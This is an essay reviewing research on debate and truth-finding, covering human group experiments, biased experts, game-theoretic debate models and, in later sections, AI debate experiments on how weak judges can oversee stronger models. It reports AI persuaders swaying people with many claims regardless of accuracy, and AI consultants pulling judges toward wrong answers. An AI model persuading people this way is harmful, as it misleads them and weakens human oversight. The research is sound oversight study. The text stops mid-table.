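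In hidden-profile tasks, a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Groups fail at these tasks mainly because members don't share those facts, but members can also fail to recognise the best answer once they have them. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt reported in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it even after receiving all the facts, because they gave more weight to the facts that fitted it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later found that groups solved hidden profiles more often when their members initially disagreed, even if nobody had started with the right answer. Disagreement made them discuss the facts for longer and more evenly, as defenders of adversarial debate would expect.

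### Like-minded groups

Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme. In a Colorado experiment, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) put 63 people into small groups of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals' anonymous answers were on average more liberal and the conservatives' were more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed less with each other than before.

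People are sometimes right to become more extreme in their views. Suppose five people start out thinking that fatigue and the lorry are equally likely to have cracked the girder. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that, on its own, makes fatigue 70% likely. If they pool their evidence, the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so all five should become almost 99% sure. But if they all read the same newspaper article, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 70%. People who hear four others agree with them can easily mistake this shared evidence for five independent pieces.

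The Colorado groups moved in opposite directions, so on any question with a right answer, at least one side must have moved away from it. But some of the topics involved values as well as facts, and for those the experiment can't show which side went wrong.

Like-minded groups can do better on purely factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2019 study in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised. One reason may be that people have less room to defend a whole outlook when they discuss a number rather than a policy.

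### Four small groups against a crowd

If people influence each other too early, they can all make the same mistake, as the five bridge inspectors did. Asking many people separately and averaging their answers could reduce this risk. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) tested an alternative, small-group discussion, on an audience of 5,180. The audience first answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions for one minute each, and agreed on answers.

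The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the thousands of individual guesses. To see how surprising that is, let b be the average error that people share and σ the spread of their guesses around that average. The expected squared error of an average of N independent answers is:

b² + σ²/N

Averaging thousands of guesses removes almost all of their random scatter, but the error people share stays the same however many join. Suppose individual guesses are on average 50 metres too high, with a spread of 100 metres. The crowd's average will be off by about 50 metres. If four groups discuss the question and their answers are on average only 20 metres too high, with a spread of 60, the average of the four will typically be off by about 36 metres. Four groups can beat the crowd only if discussion reduces the shared error.

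The groups may have done this by recognising good arguments. For example, a member might have explained that a storey is about three metres high and counted storeys from memory. But the groups may also have just ignored members whose guesses were absurd. The groups worked separately, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the rest. The result applies to general-knowledge questions whose answers are easy to check, when nobody gains from misleading the group.

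### An advantage for the side that is right

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander argues that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, meaning that it works better for the side that is right. Violence, rhetoric and storytelling are symmetric weapons, which work equally well for both sides. He limits his claim about debate to ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and says that such conditions "may or may not ever happen in real life" (quoted in LessWrong's *asymmetric weapons*).

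The bat-and-ball experiment directly tests this claim. Arguments for the right answer converted people 45% of the time and arguments for the wrong answer never did, although neither the speakers nor the listeners were especially wise. So the claim holds for at least some questions with demonstrable answers, even without ideal conditions.

On harder questions, the truth might have only a small advantage, but that could still matter because a majority vote magnifies it, as it did for the panels of judges. A vote also magnifies a disadvantage, though. If each of 101 people independently has only a 45% chance of siding with the truth after hearing a debate, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. In a later post, carried by Play Podcasts, Alexander himself raised the possibility that rational debate might favour the wrong side on some issues.

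Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* describes how people in the Amazon spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter cassava before they eat it. Suppose a sceptic says that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and that people who skip the other steps feel fine. Both claims are true, and the villagers can reply only that their grandmothers used the longer method. But the shorter method leaves some cyanide in the food, which slowly poisons people over years. Even a fair listener would side with the sceptic and be wrong, because neither side mentioned the slow poisoning, which would have decided the question.

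### Persuaders who beat champion debaters

In contrasting argument with rhetoric, Alexander also assumes that listeners can tell them apart. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how far different persuaders can change people's minds. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders had instructions to rely on facts and evidence. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

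The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
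| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

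All the persuaders argued for the same side of the same ten proposals, so being right can't explain why some did better than others. A listener who moved 13 points after talking to an AI might have moved only 8 after talking to a champion debater about the same proposal. If opponents differ that much in speed, the faster one could win while arguing the weaker side.

A defender of debate could reply that the AI was more convincing because it gave people more good reasons. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of these claims with software that extracted each one and checked it against web searches. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This suggests that claims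 persuaded listeners whether or not they were true. The evidence is only suggestive, because it compares 13 averages, and persuaders who make more claims usually also make a larger number of accurate claims.

The experiments measured agreement with policies, which can't be marked right or wrong, so they don't show whether the listeners' views became more accurate. A direct test of Alexander's claim would have the same persuaders argue for the right answer to some listeners and the wrong answer to others, as researchers have done in experiments with AI debaters. The policy experiments also had no opponent to challenge false claims, so they don't show how well the listeners would do in a debate.

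In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

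## How interests and the wish to win distort debate

People sometimes return to an old opinion because they have forgotten the argument against it. Others return because they have something to gain from the opinion, as the county's engineer may have had when he left welds out of his inspection manual. Someone with an interest in a false position may never give it up, or may go back to it later. Either way, the revision condition fails.

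### How a map of ideas bends

A person's map of ideas, like the networks in Hutchins's simulation, consists of the person's claims and the links they see among them. A public argument map can also include links that other people have noticed.

Suppose the county's engineer inspected the weld every spring and passed it. He is at fault if fatigue cracked the girder, because he missed a growing crack for years, but not if the lorry did it. Suppose the curved lines have also worn away, leaving ten weaker facts as evidence. Four favour the lorry and six favour fatigue, and each independently doubles the odds of the explanation it favours. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely and considered all ten facts would put the odds at 4 to 1 for fatigue, or 80%.

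The engineer searches hard for facts about the lorry and finds all four. He knows one fact that favours fatigue, but he never asks what else he should expect to see if fatigue were to blame, such as small cracks at the same weld on other bridges. On the five facts he has considered, the odds are 8 to 1 for the lorry, so he is 89% confident in the wrong explanation. All five facts are true and he weighs each one correctly, but he goes wrong because he searched only for evidence that would protect his record.

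The haulier's engineer then shows him a second fact that favours fatigue. His odds that the lorry was to blame fall to 4 to 1, so he can sincerely concede her point and still blame the lorry. She would have to raise three more such facts before he favoured fatigue, and the hearing may end before she can.

In *assessing a discussion*, Levine suggests mapping a discussion as a network of assertions and links, and judging each remark by criteria such as whether it makes the network larger, richer, denser or more coherent. These are good qualities, but they don't guarantee accuracy. The engineer's private map, for example, grows larger and more coherent with every fact he finds about the lorry, but it could still be inaccurate.

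### A market for reasons

Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, argues that people who want to believe something, whether for comfort or out of loyalty to a group, first need reasons that seem to show it is true. He calls such reasons rationalizations. When many people want the same belief, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying rationalizations for it. One engineer who wants to blame a lorry has to find his own reasons, but if four hundred county engineers had passed the same weld, a consultant could make a living from reports on overloaded lorries.

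If Williams is right, refuting an argument may achieve less than it seems to, because another may soon replace it. He expects demand for rationalizations to rise whenever critics threaten a belief that people want to hold, which encourages suppliers to produce more.

People who supply justifications for others' beliefs can often do so without lying, by carefully selecting true claims. People can't justify a belief to themselves with a claim they know is false. Williams cites research by Puglisi and Snyder, who found that newspapers with Democratic audiences gave more coverage to scandals involving Republican politicians, while those with Republican audiences did the reverse. Every article in both kinds of newspaper could be accurate, and their readers would still get a distorted picture of political scandals.

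Readers seem to influence a newspaper's slant more than owners do. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that slant matched readers' politics. After they accounted for readership and location, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two picked at random.

Williams accepts that people can reasonably choose a newspaper that shares their views, since a source that agrees with them will look more reliable to them. But he points out that partisans will also pay to avoid hearing the other side. They also support their party just as strongly after accepting that a claim in its favour was false, which suggests that the claim wasn't why they supported it. Williams calls his account speculative. Most of his evidence comes from American politics, where group loyalty is unusually important, so the account may apply less well to a dispute about steel.

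### Debaters who convince themselves

People often choose jobs that fit their opinions, so a lawyer's or politician's beliefs don't show whether arguing for a side changes the arguer's own mind. To test that, researchers need people who argue for sides they didn't choose. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2019), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied such people at two university-level debating competitions in Munich and Rotterdam, where a hundred teams of two debated topical motions. The organisers assigned sides at random and announced each motion only fifteen minutes before the debate.

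The debaters answered questions before the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after each debate ended. For example, before debating whether to break up large technology companies, they might estimate how likely it was that over 60% of Americans in a 2018 survey wanted more regulation of such companies. One answer to each question suited the proposition, the side in favour of the motion, and the other suited the opposition. The researchers rewarded accurate answers with a better chance of winning €30. Someone who gave a true statement a 70% probability had a 91% chance of winning if the researchers drew that question for payment.

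After only fifteen minutes of preparation, the two sides already differed on three measures:

- Their beliefs about the facts differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation, in the direction that suited each side.
- When they divided a donation worth €7 to €10 between two charities, proposition debaters gave about 32 cents more than opposition debaters to the charity that fitted the proposition's case, and 24 cents less to the other.
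- Proposition debaters gave their side a 53% chance of winning at least half of the other debates on the same motion, while opposition debaters gave it 49%. This actually happened 43% of the time.

The debaters knew that their side had been assigned at random, so the assignment was no evidence of who was right. They reported thinking of far more arguments for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for about half of the effect. Like the county's engineer, they had searched for support on one side and then failed to allow for that.

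Hearing the other side didn't undo the effect. During the debates, the gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly and the gap in donations widened slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The debaters' factual beliefs were further apart after the debates than before the tournament. The researchers compared only 18 questions and 18 charities, so they could have missed a small convergence, but they would probably have noticed if debate had removed most of the gap.

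The published version, by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), reports that self-persuasion also persisted despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. The effects were modest, and smaller than in laboratory studies, but they appeared within minutes and in people who had nothing to gain outside the tournament.

### Experts who know who hired them

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that researchers can't easily tell from real cases whether experts lean towards the side that pays them, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. To avoid this problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution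 and others for the defence.

The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment tests. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With that difference, if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups' scores didn't differ. The equivalent figure for the student debaters' factual beliefs is about 56%.

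These experts weren't supposed to be advocates. The researchers later sent them their scores to compare with the others', but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they still didn't see their own bias. Such bias is hard to expose in court because an expert who sincerely believes in his score will defend it without any sign of bad faith. The study found the effect in some experts, not all, and it doesn't show which side's scores were nearer the truth.

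### Leaving the other person to change their mind

Debaters can also do badly when nobody pays them, nobody wants to win, and everyone wants the truth. It is enough that they dislike changing their minds. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, adapt Betz's model, in which debaters move to the nearest tenable position when an argument rules out their own. Two debaters start from random positions on a few claims, and at the end each receives a payoff of

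u = w·v − d

Here v is the number of claims the debater is right about at the end, and d is the number of times the debater changed their mind about a claim. The weight w measures how much the debater cares about truth. With w = 3, one more true belief is worth up to three changes of mind.

A debater chooses premises that each of the two debaters either accepts in full or rejects in part, and a conclusion that each either accepts or rejects. These four either-or choices give sixteen strategies, which Handfield and colleagues sort into four groups. A seventeenth, leaving the debate, belongs with the refusing strategies.

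| Strategy | How the argument works | Who has to change position |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | From premises that one debater accepts to a conclusion that the same debater rejects | That debater, every time |
| Conservative | From a premise that one debater rejects, or to a conclusion that debater accepts, using only that debater's views | Never that debater, but sometimes the other |
| Compromising | Combines the two debaters' views, for example from premises the speaker accepts to a conclusion the listener accepts | Nobody, one or both, depending on where they disagree |
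| Refusing | From a premise that one debater rejects to a conclusion that the other accepts, or no argument at all | Nobody |

Bold debaters may argue against their own positions. If the county's engineer accepts that there are lines and that they are older than the saw cut, but denies that there was fatigue, he can point out that the first two claims imply fatigue. Ruling out his own position brings the debate nearer to an answer, but he then has to change his mind.

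He would do better to wait. Only one of the three positions nearest his is the truth. If he loses his position now and moves to either of the other two, he will need at least three changes of mind in all to reach the truth. If his opponent rules out those two first, he can get there with one. But if she does this by repeatedly refuting her own positions, she has to keep changing her mind instead. Each of them would therefore like the other to explore the false positions.

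The outcome depends on how much the debaters care about truth (w). Handfield and colleagues give examples from debates that last about four turns on average. At w = 2.5, the pair would do best if both used a compromising strategy, but each is tempted to switch to a conservative one, and in equilibrium at least one of them refuses to debate. At w = 9.5, the pair does best when both are bold, and this is also an equilibrium. At values in between, one debater is often bold while the other compromises and benefits from the first one's work. The researchers compare this to the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck but would prefer to let the other shovel.

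### When caring more about truth makes things worse

Groups usually become more accurate when their members care more about truth. But Handfield and colleagues found a narrow range in which caring more about truth makes groups less accurate, even if the debaters always settle on the most accurate equilibrium. In this range no fixed pair of strategies is stable, so the debaters have to choose between strategies at random.

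A simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Ann wants to argue openly only if Ben is helping to rule out false positions. Ben prefers to leave that work to Ann when she argues openly, but does it himself when she doesn't. If Ann always argued openly, Ben would stop helping. Ann would then stop arguing openly, Ben would start helping again, and the cycle would repeat.

Suppose that if Ann argues openly, she has to change her mind twice, and she gains one true belief only if Ben helps. Let w be the number of changes of mind she would accept for one true belief. If Ben helps with probability h, arguing openly is worth w·h − 2 to her. She will choose at random only if this equals zero, so h must be 2/w. Ben therefore helps two-thirds of the time when w is 3, but only half the time when w is 4. Ann argues openly equally often in both cases, because how often she does so depends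 on what Ben stands to gain and lose, which hasn't changed. As a result, caring more about true beliefs leaves her with fewer of them on average. If Ben had kept helping two-thirds of the time when w rose to 4, Ann would have argued openly every time, and he would then have left the work to her.

### Long debates with bad arguments

In the basic model every argument is valid, so no argument can rule out the truth. Handfield and colleagues then let debaters sometimes accept an invalid argument that does. Debaters cannot return to a position once an argument has ruled it out, so after that they can never be right about everything, and more valid arguments may move them further from the truth.

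When debaters make errors, long debates become dangerous for bold debaters. Suppose two bold debaters, who always argue against their own positions, have both reached the truth while some false positions remain open. They have no valid arguments left to make. If each turn carries a 10% chance that one of them makes an invalid argument, they have only a 12% chance of keeping the truth through another twenty turns (0.9²⁰). Conservative or compromising debaters may reach a stalemate earlier, with several positions still open, and stop before they make a mistake. In long debates with errors, these strategies become more accurate than bold ones. Errors also make debate less worthwhile, and when they are common, both debaters often do best to leave.

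The model probably exaggerates this danger because it doesn't let debaters reopen a question after noticing a mistake, as real debaters sometimes can. Handfield and colleagues calculated the main results exactly for debates about three claims and used simulations for larger debates, but didn't test the results on people. Their work does show that a shared wish for truth isn't enough to make people debate well.

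### Counting unanswered points

The wish to win also distorts debate, because debaters adapt to whatever the judge rewards. In some competitive debates, a point counts as conceded if the other side doesn't answer it. This rewards debaters for making more points than their opponents have time to answer.

Suppose each debater has four minutes to open and four minutes to reply. Ben spends his opening on one strong argument. Ann makes twelve weak ones, which take twenty seconds each to state and a minute each to answer. In his reply, Ben can answer only four of them, while Ann has enough time to respond to his. A judge who counts unanswered points gives Ann eight and Ben none.

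A judge who weighed the arguments would probably decide the other way. If Ben's argument multiplies the odds by 20 and each of Ann's twelve multiplies them by 1.1, hers together multiply them by only about 3.1 (1.1¹²), so Ben should win even if hers all go unanswered. But under the counting rule, he would be foolish to prepare his strong argument next time.

Debaters lose time this way even without formal scoring. In *Better debates*, tsvibt (2023) values debate because it forces people to make their evidence and logic clear, but complains that they waste effort on claims that wouldn't change anyone's conclusion. In Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate, a debater who loses any point loses the debate, which reverses the incentive to make many points. If each of Ann's twelve points had a 10% chance of containing a flaw that Ben could show, she would have a 72% chance of losing. However,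 that rule is hard on an honest debater whose case consists of many weak clues. Better scoring also doesn't stop debaters from fooling themselves. Judges in Munich and Rotterdam scored the quality of the arguments, and the debaters still came to believe in the sides they had been randomly assigned.

### How some bias can help a group

Opposed interests can also help, as when a plaintiff and a defendant each reveal what the other would hide. Popper thought that science needs some dogmatism, and a model in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) supports him. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and to resist evidence that doesn't.

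In one model, a group has to learn which of two options works more often. Option B succeeds 50% of the time and option A 49.9%. In each round, every member makes 1,000 trials of whichever option looks better to them and shares the results with everybody. The difference is so small that when one member tests A and another tests B, B does better only about 51% of the time. A run of bad luck for B can therefore persuade everyone that A is better. Everyone then stops testing B, so the group never discovers the mistake.

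Biased members sometimes ignore other people's results. They calculate λ, the probability of seeing such a result if their current beliefs are right, and accept it with probability

λᵗ

The number t measures how strong the bias is. When t is 0, they accept everything. If λ is 0.1, they accept the result 56% of the time when t is 0.25, and 18% of the time when t is 0.75. They always accept their own results.

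Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups at each setting and found that groups with stronger bias settled on B, the better option, more often. Members who preferred B were slower to abandon it after bad results, so the group kept testing both options until the evidence favoured B strongly enough to convince everyone. But biased groups took longer to agree. Every unbiased group reached agreement within 10,000 rounds, while some groups with the strongest bias still hadn't after 30,000. A group that needs a decent answer quickly may do better without the bias.

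In an earlier version of the model, members ignored any result that seemed too unlikely. Some groups then split permanently, because members who preferred A rejected the results that would have corrected them. Gabriel and O'Connor conclude that some bias can make a group more accurate, but too much can prevent it from ever agreeing.

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues more broadly that values which push scientists towards predetermined conclusions can make a scientific community more reliable, even if they make individual scientists less so. Gabriel and O'Connor's model supports only part of this. The scientists in it are stubborn, but they test honestly and share every result, including those that count against their views. A scientist who wants to protect his record may not run the test, or may keep the result to himself. A funding body could also keep scientists testing both options without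 anyone being irrational. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether the benefit carries over to real groups.

### Remedies

A common suggestion is to state an opponent's view, to the opponent's satisfaction, before attacking it. The opponent can reject a caricature, so the speaker has to learn which facts the other side relies on and how they fit together. The county's engineer never asked himself what evidence of fatigue one should expect to find, and this exercise would have required him to say.

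The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. In 1984 Lord and Lepper, who had shown people the two studies on the death penalty, worked with Elizabeth Preston to test a similar exercise. They asked participants to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced the bias, but telling people to be fair did not. The exercise makes people examine what they would otherwise skip, as having to satisfy an opponent does, though the two aren't the same. The debating study gives a rough idea of how much the remedy would help. If one-sided preparation caused about half of the debaters' self-persuasion, preparing both sides equally would remove about half of it.

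A court could hide from expert witnesses which side had hired them. An expert who doesn't know can't lean towards that side, so this should remove the bias that Murrie and colleagues found. But a lawyer could still hire five experts in this way and call only the most helpful one, unless the court also required her to disclose the other four reports.

People might also change their minds more readily if they lost less by doing so. In Handfield and colleagues' formula, halving the penalty for each change of mind has the same effect on behaviour as doubling w. A chairman could reduce the penalty by letting debaters concede a point without losing the debate. That should usually help, though it would backfire in the narrow range where caring more about truth also backfires.

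If debaters can't be made impartial, the debate needs someone else who is. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* mentions adversarial collaboration as a well-designed system and recommends making open-minded people judges, jurors or moderators. Debaters may never revise their views, so this recommendation relies on whoever decides the debate, much as Mill relied on the disinterested bystander. Schwardmann, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that a more collaborative approach might prevent self-persuasion. His study didn't include collaborative discussions, so it can't show whether they would have brought people nearer the truth.

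## Experiments with AI systems as debaters

Human debaters are expensive, and they can come to believe whichever side an organiser assigns them. AI systems can argue both sides of a question thousands of times, so researchers can use them to measure how often debate leads a judge to the right answer. Most of these researchers want to know whether people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, but their results are also evidence about the older claim that debate tends toward the truth.

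### The standard design

Researchers pick a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. They know which is right, but the judge may not. They assign each answer to a copy of a capable AI model, and the two copies argue for their answers, usually for about three rounds. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy without one. The judge can answer alone, which shows how much it already knew. It can also answer after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

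Consultancy can be an artificially weak comparison for debate when researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Suppose an adviser would pick the right answer 80% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be right 80% of the time if it argued for its own answer, but only 50% of the time if researchers assigned its answers this way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. The forced version is still a reasonable test of what happens when nobody can tell whether an adviser is honest.

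### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates between people on hard questions about long texts, and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that this worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got debate to work with AI debaters, and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

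These successes may come more from disclosing evidence to the judge than from helping the judge recognize the right answer. A judge who can't see the text needs somebody to quote the right passage, and one of the two opponents usually has a reason to. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and judges who saw a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

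### Judges with firm opinions about COVID-19

Debate faces a harder test when the judge starts with a strong opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. People on either side could misjudge that claim, since someone who believes in masks may not like to hear that some work badly.

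The judges first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate the claim or questioned a single copy, and answered again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite. Judges in both conditions could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
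| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Among sceptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points wasn't significant (p = 0.2). Among people with mainstream views, the lead was 15.2 points, but roughly half of it came from consultancy reducing their accuracy.

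The consultancy sessions also show how much it helps a persuader to be right. When the consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. Truth had an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the bat-and-ball experiment, where nobody gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. Judges can't easily check a consultant's claims about a medical study the way they can work out the price of the ball.

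People with mainstream views gave up a right answer 61% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were just warier of advice. Hearing an opponent as well seems to have protected the mainstream group, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still not very accurate. Their average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, which is lower than the consultancy judges' error.

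Rahman and colleagues based these results on 68 people who each judged many claims, so a few unusual judges could have affected the results more than if each session had a different judge. They tested climate claims only with AI judges. On COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate people of various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions. The judges told to imitate people were also more accurate than the human judges, but their training data may have included information about which COVID-19 claims are true.

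### Judges who know little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment from October 2026, with 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments on which few participants would have had firm views, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. For example, one debater might argue, correctly, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it only paid for research and then lost interest.

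Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement beforehand, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. The paper gives its results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
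| Started wrong and switched | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Started right and switched | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultants changed many people's minds, but about as often away from the truth as towards it. People who read a debate were about three times as likely to switch if they had started out wrong as if they had started out right.

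The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. But they report no direct test of one against the other, and a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't show that the two differ. A rough calculation from their figures gives mixed results. The groups' final accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance with groups this small. Their changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the 3% figure isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons the researchers made, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower.

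Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had learned that supersonic airliners existed might be better at judging what kind of flight crashed in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the original question. The researchers say this suggests that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

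However, 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests, about 0.14 without the correction). The plausible difference between the two debate groups also ranged widely, from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The benefit may carry over to related questions, but this experiment doesn't show it.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. After a debate, highly confident people were more often right. Of everyone who judged alone after the same kind of debate, including people who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more.

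The debates raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Most of them were still wrong afterward. They had more room to improve than the others, and their gain on its own wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted judges into groups of three after the experiment and counted their votes. These groups were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards, or 65% if more confident judges got more weight. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, but their confidence rose by about five points. The groups that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower gained much more from talking, perhaps because their members could contribute something of their own. The debate judges had all read the same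 debate about a subject that none of them knew well.

### Judges that are AI models

The same researchers had AI models judge the debates, and the results varied from model to model:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
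| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. Gemma answered correctly most of the time before it was given both sides' arguments, but its accuracy then fell to about chance.

One explanation is that the facts were already in most of these models' training data, so a debate added little new information but did present a fluent argument against those facts. The human judges started with accuracy close to chance and had more to learn.

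To get judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false general belief and to revise it only for strong reasons. Debate raised the accuracy of these judges from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The judges may have been following instructions without actually holding the belief.

### What a critic has to offer

Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict when debate helps an AI judge. In their experiments, no model has to defend an assigned answer. A stronger model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it. The critic, another copy of the same model, writes a critique that accepts or disputes the solution and gives reasons. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this setup with open consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

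They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the judges by a measure called macro-F1. A judge that accepted every solution would be right 70% of the time if 70% of the solutions were correct, although it would never have caught a mistake. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers score the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and average the two. For each kind of solution, the score is:

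F1 = 2 × hits/(2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The judge that accepts all 100 solutions scores 0.82 at identifying correct ones, with 70 hits and 30 false alarms. It scores 0 at identifying incorrect ones because it has no hits, so its average is only 0.41.

The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
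|---|---|---|---|---|
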